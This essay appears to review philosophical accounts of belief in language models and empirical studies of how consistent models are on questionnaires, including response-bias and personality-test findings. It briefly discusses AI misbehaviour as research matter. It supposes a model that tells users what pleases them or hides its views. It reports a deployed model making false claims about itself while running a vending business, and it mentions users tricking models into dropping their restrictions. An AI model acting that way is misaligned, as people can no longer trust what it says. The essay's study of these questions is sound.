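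When someone has only part of the pattern, and no such reason explains the gap, Schwitzgebel thinks there may be no yes-or-no answer about what they believe. Kaipeng, the Stoic who trembles on the battlefield, is an in-between case. Once we have described what he says, feels and does, there is no further fact about what he really believes. Schwitzgebel would also say that a machine with no conscious experience is at best a borderline believer, even if it behaves exactly like a believer.

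In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call Schwitzgebel's view wide dispositionalism and contrast it with narrow dispositionalism, which leaves out experience. They prefer the narrow kind, arguing that if an advanced alien species made contact, we could know that its members had beliefs while still being unsure whether they were conscious. On the wide view, evidence from a language model's text could establish a full belief only if it also established consciousness, and Schwitzgebel expects experts to disagree about machine consciousness for a long time.

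He therefore proposes a substitute, belief\*, for systems whose consciousness is in doubt. A language model has the belief\* that P if it meets roughly these conditions:

- When someone asks about P directly, the model consistently outputs P or something similar.
- It also frequently does so when P bears on another matter it is writing about, for example because P supports a conclusion that a user has asked about.
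- It rarely denies P, professes ignorance about it, or denies what plainly follows from P and its other beliefs\*.
- If P and its other beliefs\* plainly imply Q, and Q matters to the text it is about to produce, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes a later output of Q easier.
- All of this stays fairly stable unless the model receives new evidence against P.

Suppose that a model says "traffic fell after the charge came in" in each of a hundred sessions. It meets the first condition, but its consistent statements establish only one disposition out of a large set. If a user then asks it for a bus timetable for the same streets, and it allows for the delays that were usual before the charge, it fails the second condition and probably the fourth. No number of further direct questions would have revealed this failure.

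Schwitzgebel put direct questions to two language models in March 2025. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs, sometimes the reverse, and sometimes declined to choose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked which element lies two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, answered iron and gave its atomic number as 27. It then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and changed its answer to cobalt. Schwitzgebel judged that language models generally did not meet the conditions, although they came close on common knowledge such as the capital of France. His verdict applies to the systems of early 2025, because developers have since replaced both models and he wrote that the situation was changing fast. Better knowledge of chemistry would make the answers about manganese more consistent, but not the answers about breakfast.

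Contradictory answers are not conclusive either. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that failing a task that a capacity should enable shows that a model lacks the capacity only if nothing else explains the failure equally well. For instance, models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as individual letters. Similarly, a model with a settled view of the congestion charge might contradict itself on a questionnaire item that contains a double negative. But a researcher who can always explain away contradictions can defend any claim about a model's attitudes, so the explanation must be testable, in this case by rewriting the item without the double negative.

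### Interpretationism

Beliefs are hard to identify from behaviour partly because actions also depend on desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Robert Stalnaker, who defines desire and belief in terms of each other. Someone who desires P is inclined to do what would bring P about if their beliefs were true. Someone who believes P is inclined to do what would satisfy their desires if P and their other beliefs were true. A model that recommends a congestion charge to a mayor may have the goal of cutting traffic and expect the charge to do so, or it may have the goal of pleasing the mayor and expect him to like the recommendation.

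Interpretationists, including Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in ways that those attitudes make sense of. Dennett wrote that a system whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Davidson imagined an interpreter who starts without knowing a speaker's language or opinions and works out both together from behaviour. David Lewis set a similar problem about a man called Karl, but let the interpreter use every physical fact about him. If the subject were a language model, Lewis's interpreter could inspect its weights, but Davidson's could use only its behaviour.

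Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to language models in *What does ChatGPT want?* *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarizes their approach as looking for entities whose behaviour one can predict by attributing a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. Without the last requirement, anyone could "predict" a model perfectly by positing a new mind for every sentence. Goldstein and Lederman conclude that a model, taken across all its conversations, is not predictable enough in this way.

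Suppose a researcher applies this method to a model's statements by giving it 40 transport-planning tasks, half from users who support a congestion charge and half from users who oppose one. The model recommends a charge to 19 of the 20 supporters and 3 of the 20 opponents. The hypothesis that it wants cities to have congestion charges predicts a recommendation every time and is right in 22 of the 40 cases. The hypothesis that it wants to please the user is right in 36, the 19 supporters who were recommended a charge and the 17 opponents who were not. An interpretationist should therefore attribute the desire to please. If the researcher had recruited only supporters, both hypotheses would have been right in 19 of 20 cases, and the model would have appeared to favor congestion charges consistently.

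On this account, statements are behaviour, so consistent statements are evidence of attitudes. But an attribution that predicts only a model's answers to a questionnaire adds nothing to the observation that the model tends to give those answers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a case where an attribution explains much more. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a simulated town, Smallville, whose inhabitants were programs that used a language model together with a written record of their observations, plans and goals. One inhabitant, whose initial description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and worked their suggestions into the plan. The goal explains these conversations, which an observer would otherwise have little reason to connect.

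Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), find it suggestive that models adjust their strategy in economic games and that coding agents carry out long plans, revising them when something fails. They still regard it as an open question whether language models have beliefs and desires. A user usually supplies the agent's goal, and a new session typically starts without memories of the last one. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea, because a small change in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour.

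They suggest two replies. Perhaps each session produces a separate agent with its own desires, so one agent wants to play chess and another wants to write poetry. Or perhaps the model has a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and does not say what it believes. Each reply preserves the idea that models have attitudes but weakens stated positions as evidence of them. If every session has its own agent, an answer in one session is no longer direct evidence about the agent in another. If the model does not say what it believes, the questionnaire measures what the model expects the user to like. The two replies also lead to different predictions, because a model that aims to please the user should change its answers with the user's apparent wishes but not with irrelevant changes in wording.

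Some readers will accept that a model is interpretable in this way but deny that it has real beliefs. They can still say that it has what Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as a believer's, even if there is more to believing than that. Like belief\*, the term lets researchers work on prediction without addressing consciousness.

### Representationalism

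Schwitzgebel notes that interpretationism implies that a figure of solid balsa wood would believe plaid dungarees are hideous if it somehow always behaved exactly like a person who finds them hideous. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Representationalists reject it because they take a belief to be an internal state that represents the world as being a certain way and plays the right part in producing behaviour, and solid balsa wood contains no such states.

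Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum raised this kind of objection in *Against Dispositionalism* (2018). According to Schwitzgebel, they argue that a scientific account should define belief in terms of the cognitive architecture underneath the pattern. Part of the appeal is that beliefs could then explain behavior. If someone avoids dungarees because she believes they are hideous, the belief ought to be something other than her tendency to avoid them.

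Schwitzgebel replies that "because" does not always introduce a hidden mechanism, since a glass can break because it was fragile. He also thinks that studying human architecture would yield a theory of human, or perhaps mammalian, belief, when the question was about belief in general. Two people, Trina and Jordan, might have all the same dispositions concerning dungarees but work quite differently inside. If we reserved the word "belief" for Trina, we would immediately want another word for what the two have in common, because we use that to decide which birthday presents to avoid. We would soon use the new word as we now use "belief".

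Trina and Jordan make a good case for a common word, but they leave a practical problem. A disposition covers circumstances that nobody has tried, so researchers can observe only part of the pattern. If two models have given identical answers so far, a difference in their internal states may show which of them will act differently later. Dispositionalists therefore have as much reason as anyone to examine internal states, as evidence about the pattern. Representationalists also need evidence from behaviour to establish what an internal state represents.

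Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards for deciding when a language model's internal state is enough like a belief to count as one. Researchers usually look for such states with a probe, a small program trained to read information from a model's activations, the temporary numbers the model computes while processing text. Suppose a probe is meant to detect whether a model treats a sentence as true, and researchers apply it to the sentence "traffic fell after the charge came in".

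- Accuracy: on matters the model is in a position to know about, the readings should generally match the facts. If traffic did fall and the training text reported it, the probe should read "true".
- Coherence: the readings should fit together logically. "Traffic did not fall" should come out false, and "traffic and pollution both fell" should not come out more probable than "traffic fell".
- Uniformity: the same method of reading should work on other subjects, such as chemistry or geography.
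- Use: the state should help to produce what the model does. If researchers alter the activations so that the probe reads "false", the model should change its answer about traffic, and also its bus timetable.

Consistent statements alone do not meet any of these standards, because the standards apply to internal states. Logically coherent answers might come from a coherent internal state or from many separately learned sentences. The accuracy standard also does not clearly apply to a claim like "cities should charge drivers", which has no agreed answer to check against. This makes it hard to tell whether a probe has found the model's own evaluation or something else, such as its estimate of what most writers think. The other three standards could still apply.

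Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a small model that meets parts of this test without making any statements. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the rules or the board. It learned to produce mostly legal moves. Using probes on its activations, the researchers could tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%, about one square per board. When they altered the activations to represent a different position, the model tended to choose moves that were legal in that position. The representation was therefore accurate and the model used it, but a model trained only on Othello cannot show uniformity across subjects. Othello-GPT represents the board without ever asserting that a square is black, and a model can also make a statement without a matching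 representation.

### Belief and acceptance

Even a representation that guides what a model writes may not be a belief. Chalmers points out that one can suppose it is raining, without believing it, to work out whether the match would go ahead. A model writing a speech against the congestion charge may well represent the claim that the charge harms shopkeepers and use it to choose the next argument, without being disposed to rely on it anywhere else.

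In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defines belief as a disposition to feel that a proposition is true, whether or not one reasons from it, and acceptance as a policy of using a proposition as a premise, whether or not one feels it to be true. One can decide to accept something but cannot simply decide to believe it. A defence lawyer who privately thinks her client is guilty may still accept for the length of a trial that he is innocent, and choose witnesses and plan questions on that basis. Hamblin used "acceptance" for what speakers do in public, whereas Cohen's acceptance is a policy for reasoning that a person may never mention.

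In the same year, Michael Bratman stressed the role of context. In his example, someone planning building work has only rough estimates from the plumber, the carpenter and the electrician. To decide whether he can afford the project, he takes it for granted that each job will cost the top of its range. If a friend then offered him a bet on the final bill, he would reason from a lower figure. His belief about the cost depends on his evidence and is the same in both situations, but what he accepts depends on what he is trying to do and how bad it would be to get it wrong.

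This is a problem for Walton's scheme and Godden's criterion, two proposals for inferring beliefs from commitments. Both give weight to whether a speaker uses a position as a premise in practical reasoning, but the lawyer and the builder do this with propositions they do not believe. The test therefore has to include a change of purpose. If a model has argued that the charge harms shopkeepers, a researcher could open a separate session and ask it to forecast the takings of city-centre shops as accurately as it can. If the forecast does not reflect the claim, the model had at most accepted it for the speech. If the claim shapes the forecast, as well as a loan assessment and advice to someone opening a café, acceptance for a particular purpose is a poor explanation.

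Even perfectly consistent speech cannot distinguish belief from acceptance, because a good advocate keeps to her premises throughout, whether or not she believes them. Cohen's definition also brings back the problem of experience, since a system without feelings could accept propositions in his sense but could not believe any of them. Bratman's example, by contrast, does not depend on how the builder feels.

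### Speech as role-play

Advocates take on a position and actors take on a whole character. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that we should think of everything a chatbot says as spoken in character, including what it says as its ordinary helpful self. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A model says that it has thought of an object and answers the user's questions with yes or no. When the user gives up, it names an object that fits all its answers. If the user then has the program generate that final reply again, it may name a different object that fits equally well. The model had never settled on an object. (A model that can write private notes before it replies could settle on one there.)

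The answers in such a game are consistent because each new answer has to fit the earlier ones. A model's opinions over a long conversation could arise in the same way. Its early answers would fit many possible characters, later ones would narrow the range, and the model need not have had any view about congestion charges at the start. Regenerating an answer from an early point in the conversation would show how much was still undecided.

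Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, notes that Shanahan and colleagues offer role-play mainly as a way to use everyday psychological words "without falling into the trap of anthropomorphism", and do not firmly deny that models have mental states. Shevlin adapts role-play into the stronger view that models are mere role-players with no mental states. Mallory (2023) takes a related approach in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treating chatbot output as make-believe.

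For self-reports, two observations favour the stronger view. People constantly write about their thoughts and feelings, so a model trained on their text would make similar claims about itself whether or not they were true. Some of these self-reports are also plainly false. When Anthropic had a copy of its model Claude run a vending business in its offices, the model said it had visited an address in person and would deliver goods wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". These claims fitted the role of a shopkeeper but gave no information about the system.

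Shevlin's main reply is that role-play normally requires an actor. An audience can predict how an improvised character will behave because a real person has intentions about how to portray it. If a language model has no mental states, something else must explain why treating it as a helpful assistant predicts its behaviour so well. One possible explanation compares the model's output to exquisite corpse, a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a drawing or story after seeing only a fragment of it. The result can be coherent even though nobody planned the whole. Shevlin finds the comparison fair for models that have had only the first stage of training, because they tend to drift between voices. He finds it less convincing for models after post-training, which keep up one fairly steady character with many users.

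This reply does not show that there is an actor with views of its own, since consistent training could also produce a consistent character. But consistency does affect whether we can say the model is merely playing the assistant. We say that an actor is merely playing Iago because he behaves differently once he goes home. If a model had the assistant's dispositions in nearly every circumstance, including when it wrote code and drew up budgets, a narrow dispositionalist would have no reason to attribute them to anyone but the model. A representationalist could still ask whether the model contains a separate set of states from which it computes what the assistant would say.

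### Which entity would have the attitude

A researcher can apply any of these accounts to the weights, to one instance or to a persona, and may get a different answer for each. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers looks for something that processes the inputs and produces the outputs, persists through a conversation, is coherent, has the beliefs and desires it appears to have, and forms a single system. He rejects the model itself, meaning the function that the weights define, because it is an abstract object, does not change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different contexts. He also rejects particular computers, because successive parts of a conversation may run on computers in different states, and one computer may serve many users at once.

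The remaining candidate is the instance, whichever computers it runs on. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues for a similar candidate, a virtual entity tied to the conversation's thread of memory. If a company switches a conversation to another model halfway through, Chalmers thinks the same thread continues, while Beckmann and Butlin think one mind replaces another.

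One argument relies on research into how Claude writes rhymes. Asked to follow the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and researchers found an internal representation of "rabbit" before Claude had begun the line. If another model took over after "His hunger", it would receive those words but not Claude's plan to end with "rabbit", and it might end with "habit" instead.

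Jonathan Birch rejects all of these candidates. He thinks successive steps of computation are connected only by the transcript and the similarity of the weights, which is too little for anything with a mind to persist. Beckmann and Butlin answer that each step also draws on stored results from earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, predicting a token after a hundred others involves 64,000 such links to earlier steps. But they also explain that when a conversation moves to a new server, the same model usually rebuilds those results almost exactly from the transcript. Birch could reply that the transcript and the weights were therefore enough to determine everything the links carried.

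An instance can also change character partway through, such as when a user tricks it into dropping its usual restrictions. Beckmann and Butlin therefore add two more candidates, a persona within one conversation and a persona across all of a model's conversations. They regard a persona as a stable profile of dispositions that recurs and that people can recognize, so a character the model plays for only three replies, such as a medieval monk, may not qualify. Their clearest example is the default assistant. Measurements of activations provide some evidence that personas have an identifiable basis inside the model.

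How to interpret ten matching answers from separate sessions depends on which entity holds the attitude. If it is the weights, or a persona that persists across conversations, the answers are ten observations of one attitude. If each instance has its own attitude, each answer is a single observation of a different one, and the agreement shows only that instances of this model tend to start out alike. Monday's speech for the charge and Tuesday's against it would be evidence against a single attitude held by the weights, unless the instructions explained the difference. If the attitudes belong to instances, the speeches are not a problem, because two instances can disagree.

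The table compares the accounts for any entity one chooses.

| Account | What a model would need | What consistent statements alone would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism, including belief\* | A stable pattern of asserting the proposition, drawing conclusions from it and relying on it in other tasks | The disposition to assert it when asked |
| Wide dispositionalism | The same pattern, plus dispositions to have the matching conscious experiences | The disposition to assert it, and nothing about experience |
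| Interpretationism | Beliefs and desires that together predict a wide range of behaviour better than rival attributions | That an attribution predicts answers to questions |
| Representationalism | An internal state with the right content that helps to produce behaviour | That something inside produces the answers, but not what it represents |
| Belief as distinct from acceptance | Reliance on the proposition across tasks with different purposes | Belief, or acceptance for the purposes of the conversation |
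| Role-play, in its strong form | An attitude that does not belong only to the character | That the model can keep to a character |

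## Questionnaires put to models: rewording and response bias

Researchers can start testing whether a stated position is steady by repeating the question. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations repeatedly answered seven rating questions about healthcare cases. The median model gave its most common answer in 63% to 84% of trials, depending on the question. Random choice would give about 20% on a five-point scale and 14% on a seven-point one. So models vary somewhat even when the prompt stays the same. But a model that habitually picks one option would also answer consistently, so most researchers have changed the wording, the answer scale or the length of the reply to see whether the position stays the same.

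### What counted as consistent in 2024

In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) collected 239 policy statements from websites that match voters with parties in seven European countries. For each statement they prepared three paraphrases, a negation using "not", and an opposite that avoided "not" (for example, by replacing "raise" with "lower"). They put these to six models under six different instructions, with the two answer labels in both orders, and sampled 30 answers to each prompt. They counted a model's answer to a statement as reliable only if it passed every test, which required the model to keep the same side across paraphrases and switch sides for the negation and the opposite.

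They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for systematic disagreement. A respondent with a settled view should score near 1 on paraphrases and near −1 on negations and opposites. Six students answered a sample of 50 statements for comparison. (The "B" in a model's name stands for billions of parameters, or weights.)

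| Respondent | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |

The largest model looks as steady as the students on paraphrases. But a respondent who agreed with everything would also do well on those, and Llama 2 70B got only about halfway to the students' score on negations. The students also fell well short of −1, so some of the difficulty comes from the sentences themselves.

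Ceron and colleagues also distinguished a political bias, a reliable preference on a single policy, from a political worldview, which requires related preferences to fit together. On the statements that passed every test, the larger models sided mostly with left-wing parties. They had biases but no overall worldview by this standard, because they favoured environmental protection and the welfare state but also law-and-order policies associated with the right, and took no clear side on migration.

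Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reported more encouraging results. They used GPT-4 to write about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and compared each model's answers across paraphrases, across related questions on one topic, between multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and across four languages. Their score measures how much the probabilities of the options differ across a model's answers, from 0 when they are identical to about 0.46 when the model switches completely between two options. On related questions, Llama 3 70B averaged 0.19 and human participants 0.29. Moore and colleagues concluded that models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as people, and that earlier reports of instability had mostly concerned smaller models.

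However, Moore and colleagues' comparison with people favours the models, because they could read a model's probabilities directly but had only a single choice from each person. A model that put 60% on "yes" for every question would score 0, meaning perfect consistency, while a person who was equally torn would say "yes" to some questions and "no" to others, and would look inconsistent. This may also help explain why base models, which have had no post-training, scored as more consistent than the assistants made from them, because a base model with no preference between the options would do very well on this measure.

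A habit of saying "yes" could also affect how consistent models appear. Moore and colleagues found that models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics such as Thanksgiving than on controversial ones such as euthanasia. But in the English questions about the United States, "yes" meant support for the topic in 94% of the uncontroversial cases and 65% of the controversial ones, so a model that always said "yes" would show the same pattern. The researchers treated consistency as necessary for having a value, but they did not claim to have found values in the models, and they set aside whether models have beliefs.

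### Changing the scale, the order and the length

Survey designers expect equivalent answer scales to produce equivalent answers. One item in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) asks how much of a problem it is that people are too easily offended, with option A as "major problem" and option C as "not a problem". A second version swaps the two, so respondents who have an opinion should change letters to give the same answer. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that models' answers to an international opinion survey varied greatly when researchers reversed the direction of the options or changed the reply format, although neither change affected the meaning.

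In *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?* (2026), Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues tested this on a larger scale, pairing 1,235 opinion questions with five reworded answer scales and six orders of the options. They ran eight models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Before tuning, the models favoured options near the top of the list and sometimes gave opposite opinions on the same question. Tuning cut the variation in responses by about half. Removing the option letters made the tuned models more consistent when the options were in random order, presumably because a letter such as "A" has associations of its own.

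Moore and colleagues found that base models were more consistent than tuned ones, but a model could score well on their measure without preferring any option. Kandlinger and colleagues' result suggests that consistency doesn't come from pretraining alone, since developers can add it afterwards. The tuning may have given the models settled opinions, or it may only have taught them how answer scales work.

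Personality questionnaires raise the same problem for traits. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave more than two dozen models two standard questionnaires with 71 items in all. They presented the items in 250 random orders and, in another test, reworded each item 100 ways. In the main experiments they always took the most likely token, so that differences between runs would come from the prompts. Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale.

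Tosato and colleagues regard this as substantial instability. It's smaller than it may sound, since a model that answered 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the other would have a standard deviation of 0.3. They also had no comparison with one person answering in many question orders, since their human norms describe how much people differ from one another.

Question order mattered only when the model could see its earlier answers. Including those answers made the responses of models with fewer than 50 billion parameters much more variable, but made those of the four larger models steadier.

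Tosato and colleagues found that models' answers generally varied more between runs when the models wrote out their reasoning first. They drew tokens partly at random both with and without reasoning. They suggest that each run produced a different justification, which led to a different answer. A model with a settled self-description might be expected to arrive at that description each time it reasoned.

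Questionnaires also call for much shorter answers than most users do. Nair and Wang (2026), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values that five models seemed to favour in short and long replies. For the short replies, the models chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether Emma should publicly disclose her health status. Disclosure was linked to values such as honesty and courage, and silence was linked to values such as privacy and independence. Nair and Wang fed the choices into a rating system designed for players in team games. When a model chose an action, the values linked to it gained points and those linked to the other action lost points.

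For the long replies, they asked the models for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, in an order that reflected the models' own values. Another model, GPT-4o, matched each argument to values from the same list, and values that tended to appear earlier scored higher. The scores from short and long replies correlated only weakly. Lists of 5 arguments also gave rather different values from lists of 10 or 20. Post-training improved agreement modestly. In the long replies, the models were more consistent about everyday dilemmas than about public issues such as crime and technology.

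Some of the mismatch may come from the measures. The reliability of a measure is how well it correlates with a repeat of itself, and two measures can be expected to correlate no higher than

√(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

If both reliabilities were 0.5, even a model with one fixed set of values would show a correlation of only 0.5 between short and long replies. Nair and Wang partly checked reliability by drawing ten long replies to each question, and the replies from one model, OLMo 7B, were inconsistent. Choosing an action is also a different task from ranking reasons for it, and people's answers to the two might not match perfectly either. All the models compared had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones. For models of this size, though, a multiple-choice answer is a poor guide to what the model will emphasize in an essay.

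### Separating a trait from a response bias

A model that answered 4 to every item would pass any test of paraphrase, order or repetition, because its answers would never change. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models, and five gave the same number for every item. The other 51 varied their answers, but they could still have leaned towards one end of the scale. Meyer and colleagues estimate this response bias separately from the trait being measured.

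Their method depends on how the items are keyed. Agreement with a forward-keyed item indicates more of the trait, and agreement with a reverse-keyed item indicates less. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. They model each answer as

answer = m + k × (θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), θ is the respondent's trait, and b is the response bias. The keying k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. Because k multiplies only the trait, reversing an item reverses the trait's effect without changing the bias.

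Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. If F is a respondent's mean answer to the forward items and R is the mean answer to the reverse items, then

F = m + (θ − m) + b = θ + b

R = m − (θ − m) + b = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting R from F cancels the bias and leaves 2θ − 2m, while adding them cancels the trait and leaves 2m + 2b. Rearranging gives

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose two models answer a questionnaire about carefulness. Both average 4.5 on forward items such as "I am careful", but on reverse items such as "I am careless", Model P averages 4.1 and Model Q averages 1.7.

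| | Forward mean F | Reverse mean R | Trait θ | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 4.5 | 4.1 | 3 + 0.4/2 = 3.2 | 8.6/2 − 3 = 1.3 |
| Model Q | 4.5 | 1.7 | 3 + 2.8/2 = 4.4 | 6.2/2 − 3 = 0.1 |

Model Q's answers describe it as careful however the items are worded. Model P gives agreeing answers to nearly every item, including those that describe it as careless, and has hardly any of the trait. A questionnaire with only forward items would score both models at 4.5, and adding more forward items would not distinguish them.

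Most questionnaires lie somewhere between all-forward and balanced. To score one, researchers flip the answers to reverse items, so that 1 becomes 5 and 2 becomes 4, and average everything. If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the model's equation implies an expected score of

θ + (1 − 2p) × b

Reversing half the items removes the bias from the score. If only one-fifth are reversed, which is fairly common, model P would score 3.2 + 0.6 × 1.3, or about 4.0, and would still look careful. By choosing the items, a tester could give model P almost any score between 4.5, with only forward items, and 1.9, with only reversed items. Model Q's score would stay between 4.5 and 4.3.

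### Fifty-six models compared with people

Meyer and colleagues tested 46 models whose weights anyone can download and ten proprietary ones, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. They treated each model as one respondent and, in the main condition, asked every item in a separate session. The personality questionnaire covers the Big Five dimensions, and 20,993 people had already answered it.

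If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who score high on forward items should score low on reverse items, and mean scores on the two sets of items should correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias, the same respondents will score high on both sets, and the correlation should be positive.

| Correlation between forward and reverse means | 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers | 20,993 people |
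|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.73 | 0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.64 | 0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | 0.81 | 0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | 0.68 | 0.59 | −0.82 |

Under the equation, and assuming that trait and bias are unrelated across respondents, the correlation ρ (rho) converts directly into the share of the variance between respondents that comes from bias:

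bias share = (1 + ρ)/2

For neuroticism, bias accounts for 84% of the variance between models and 9% of the variance between people. Across the five dimensions, the figures range from 81% to 90% for models and from 9% to 16% for people. Excluding the five models that always gave the same number lowers the range for models only to about 78% to 87%. The 56 models are not independent respondents, since many belong to the same few families and were presumably trained on similar data, but that could hardly turn a strong negative correlation into a strong positive one.

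Some of these models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, rather than all leaning towards "agree". Each kept its lean from item to item, most reliably within one questionnaire. So the bias is a real and fairly stable disposition to favour one end of the scale, rather than a disposition to worry or keep calm.

Meyer and colleagues then widened the test to 29 instruments, their term for scales or tasks that each measure one thing. Five measured the personality dimensions and 24 measured willingness to take risks, some with questions and others with choices between gambles. A gambling task can be reverse-keyed too, by making option A the risky choice in some problems and option B in others, so that a respondent who prefers risk will switch letters and one who favors the letter B will keep choosing it.

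They wanted to know what makes an instrument look reliable. Psychologists usually judge this by internal consistency, the extent to which respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For k items with an average correlation of r between pairs,

alpha = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

When models answered instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the items correlated with each other at an average r of 0.61. Ten items correlated at that level would have an alpha of 0.94, which most psychologists would take as a sign that they measure a single trait. On balanced instruments, r fell to about zero, and alpha was sometimes negative. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated with r at −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people.

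The equation explains the collapse. When models differ mainly in bias, a model with a high bias scores high on every forward item, so the forward items correlate with one another. Flipping the answers to the reverse items makes the same model score low on those, so forward and reverse items correlate negatively. In a balanced instrument, the positive and negative correlations roughly cancel out. People's answers were much more consistent than models' on balanced instruments, as a real trait would predict. A high alpha in models therefore mostly indicates that the questionnaire has few reverse-keyed items.

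Several checks support this reading. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in ten versions of the procedure, which varied whether models saw earlier items, how the researchers obtained the answer and whether the scale ran backwards. It was also similar in small and large models. Models often mishandle the word "not", so Meyer and colleagues repeated the forward–reverse comparison on the personality questionnaire using only reverse items without negation, and the results barely changed.

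More capable models did somewhat better. Among the open-weight models, bias declined only slightly with size, and the trend was not statistically significant for any dimension. Across the instruments with both kinds of item, the size of the bias averaged 0.48 for open-weight models, 0.23 for proprietary ones and 0.09 for the average person. The typical proprietary model was about as biased as the typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but roughly twice as biased on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions about proprietary models as a group, and Meyer and colleagues present those results as descriptive. Still, the gap is large enough that researchers should not assume a leading commercial model has the bias typical of open-weight ones. They can estimate a particular model's bias directly from balanced items.

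### Whether the models share a disposition

The paper concludes that the profiles are artifacts of the instruments and not properties of the models. Its best-known figures support a narrower conclusion, because they concern differences between models. If all 56 models had a true agreeableness of 4.4 and differed only in bias, the formula would attribute 100% of the variance between them to bias. Internal consistency on a balanced scale would be around zero, even though every model would be agreeable. Neither the 81% to 90% nor the −0.95 can rule out this possibility.

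The trait estimates for individual models are better evidence, since a shared disposition would cluster the estimates far from the midpoint. Meyer and colleagues report that the models cluster near the midpoint on all five dimensions, while people spread out along the trait axis. This counts against a strong trait common to all the models tested.

The estimated trait is less informative for heavily biased models, because answers can't go beyond the ends of the scale. A model that answers 5 to everything has F = R = 5, so its estimated trait is exactly 3. The questionnaire has detected nothing in this case, even though the score looks like an average personality. A less extreme model with a trait of 4.4 and a bias of 1.3 should average 5.7 on forward items, but its forward mean can't exceed 5. With a reverse mean of 2.9, its estimated trait would be at most 4.05. Strong bias therefore pulls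 estimates towards the midpoint and can hide part of a real trait.

Tosato and colleagues' results suggest that larger models share a flattering profile. In their default assistant role, they tended to score higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism, narcissism and psychopathy. A lean towards one end of the response scale would not explain this pattern, because most items are forward-keyed and the lean would have pushed all the scores in the same direction. Post-training could produce the profile in many models, either by making them generally behave pleasantly or by teaching them to describe themselves that way.

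Meyer and colleagues consider a similar possibility, that models choose socially desirable answers. They argue that this would appear in their analysis as trait variance, and they found little. But that holds only if some models do it more than others, because an equal tendency in all of them would shift the average trait without adding to the variance. Here too the averages are more informative, preferably those for the proprietary models, whose answers are least distorted by bias.

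### Whether the items suit the models

The personality questionnaire includes items such as "I like to go to parties", which make little sense for something without a body or a social life. A respondent who can't make sense of a question may well just choose a number they favour. Meyer and colleagues raise this problem themselves and leave open whether the fault lies in the questionnaires or in the models.

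Their gambling tasks are the most relevant evidence, because choosing between two lotteries does not require a body. Internal consistency also fell to around zero or below on these tasks when the risky option changed position. Bias was larger across the risk instruments (0.51) than on the personality questionnaire (0.30), which party-going items alone would not explain. The researchers suggest that training text contains more about personality tests than about risk instruments, so models may have learned how people usually answer them. If so, some of the better performance on personality reflects familiarity with the test.

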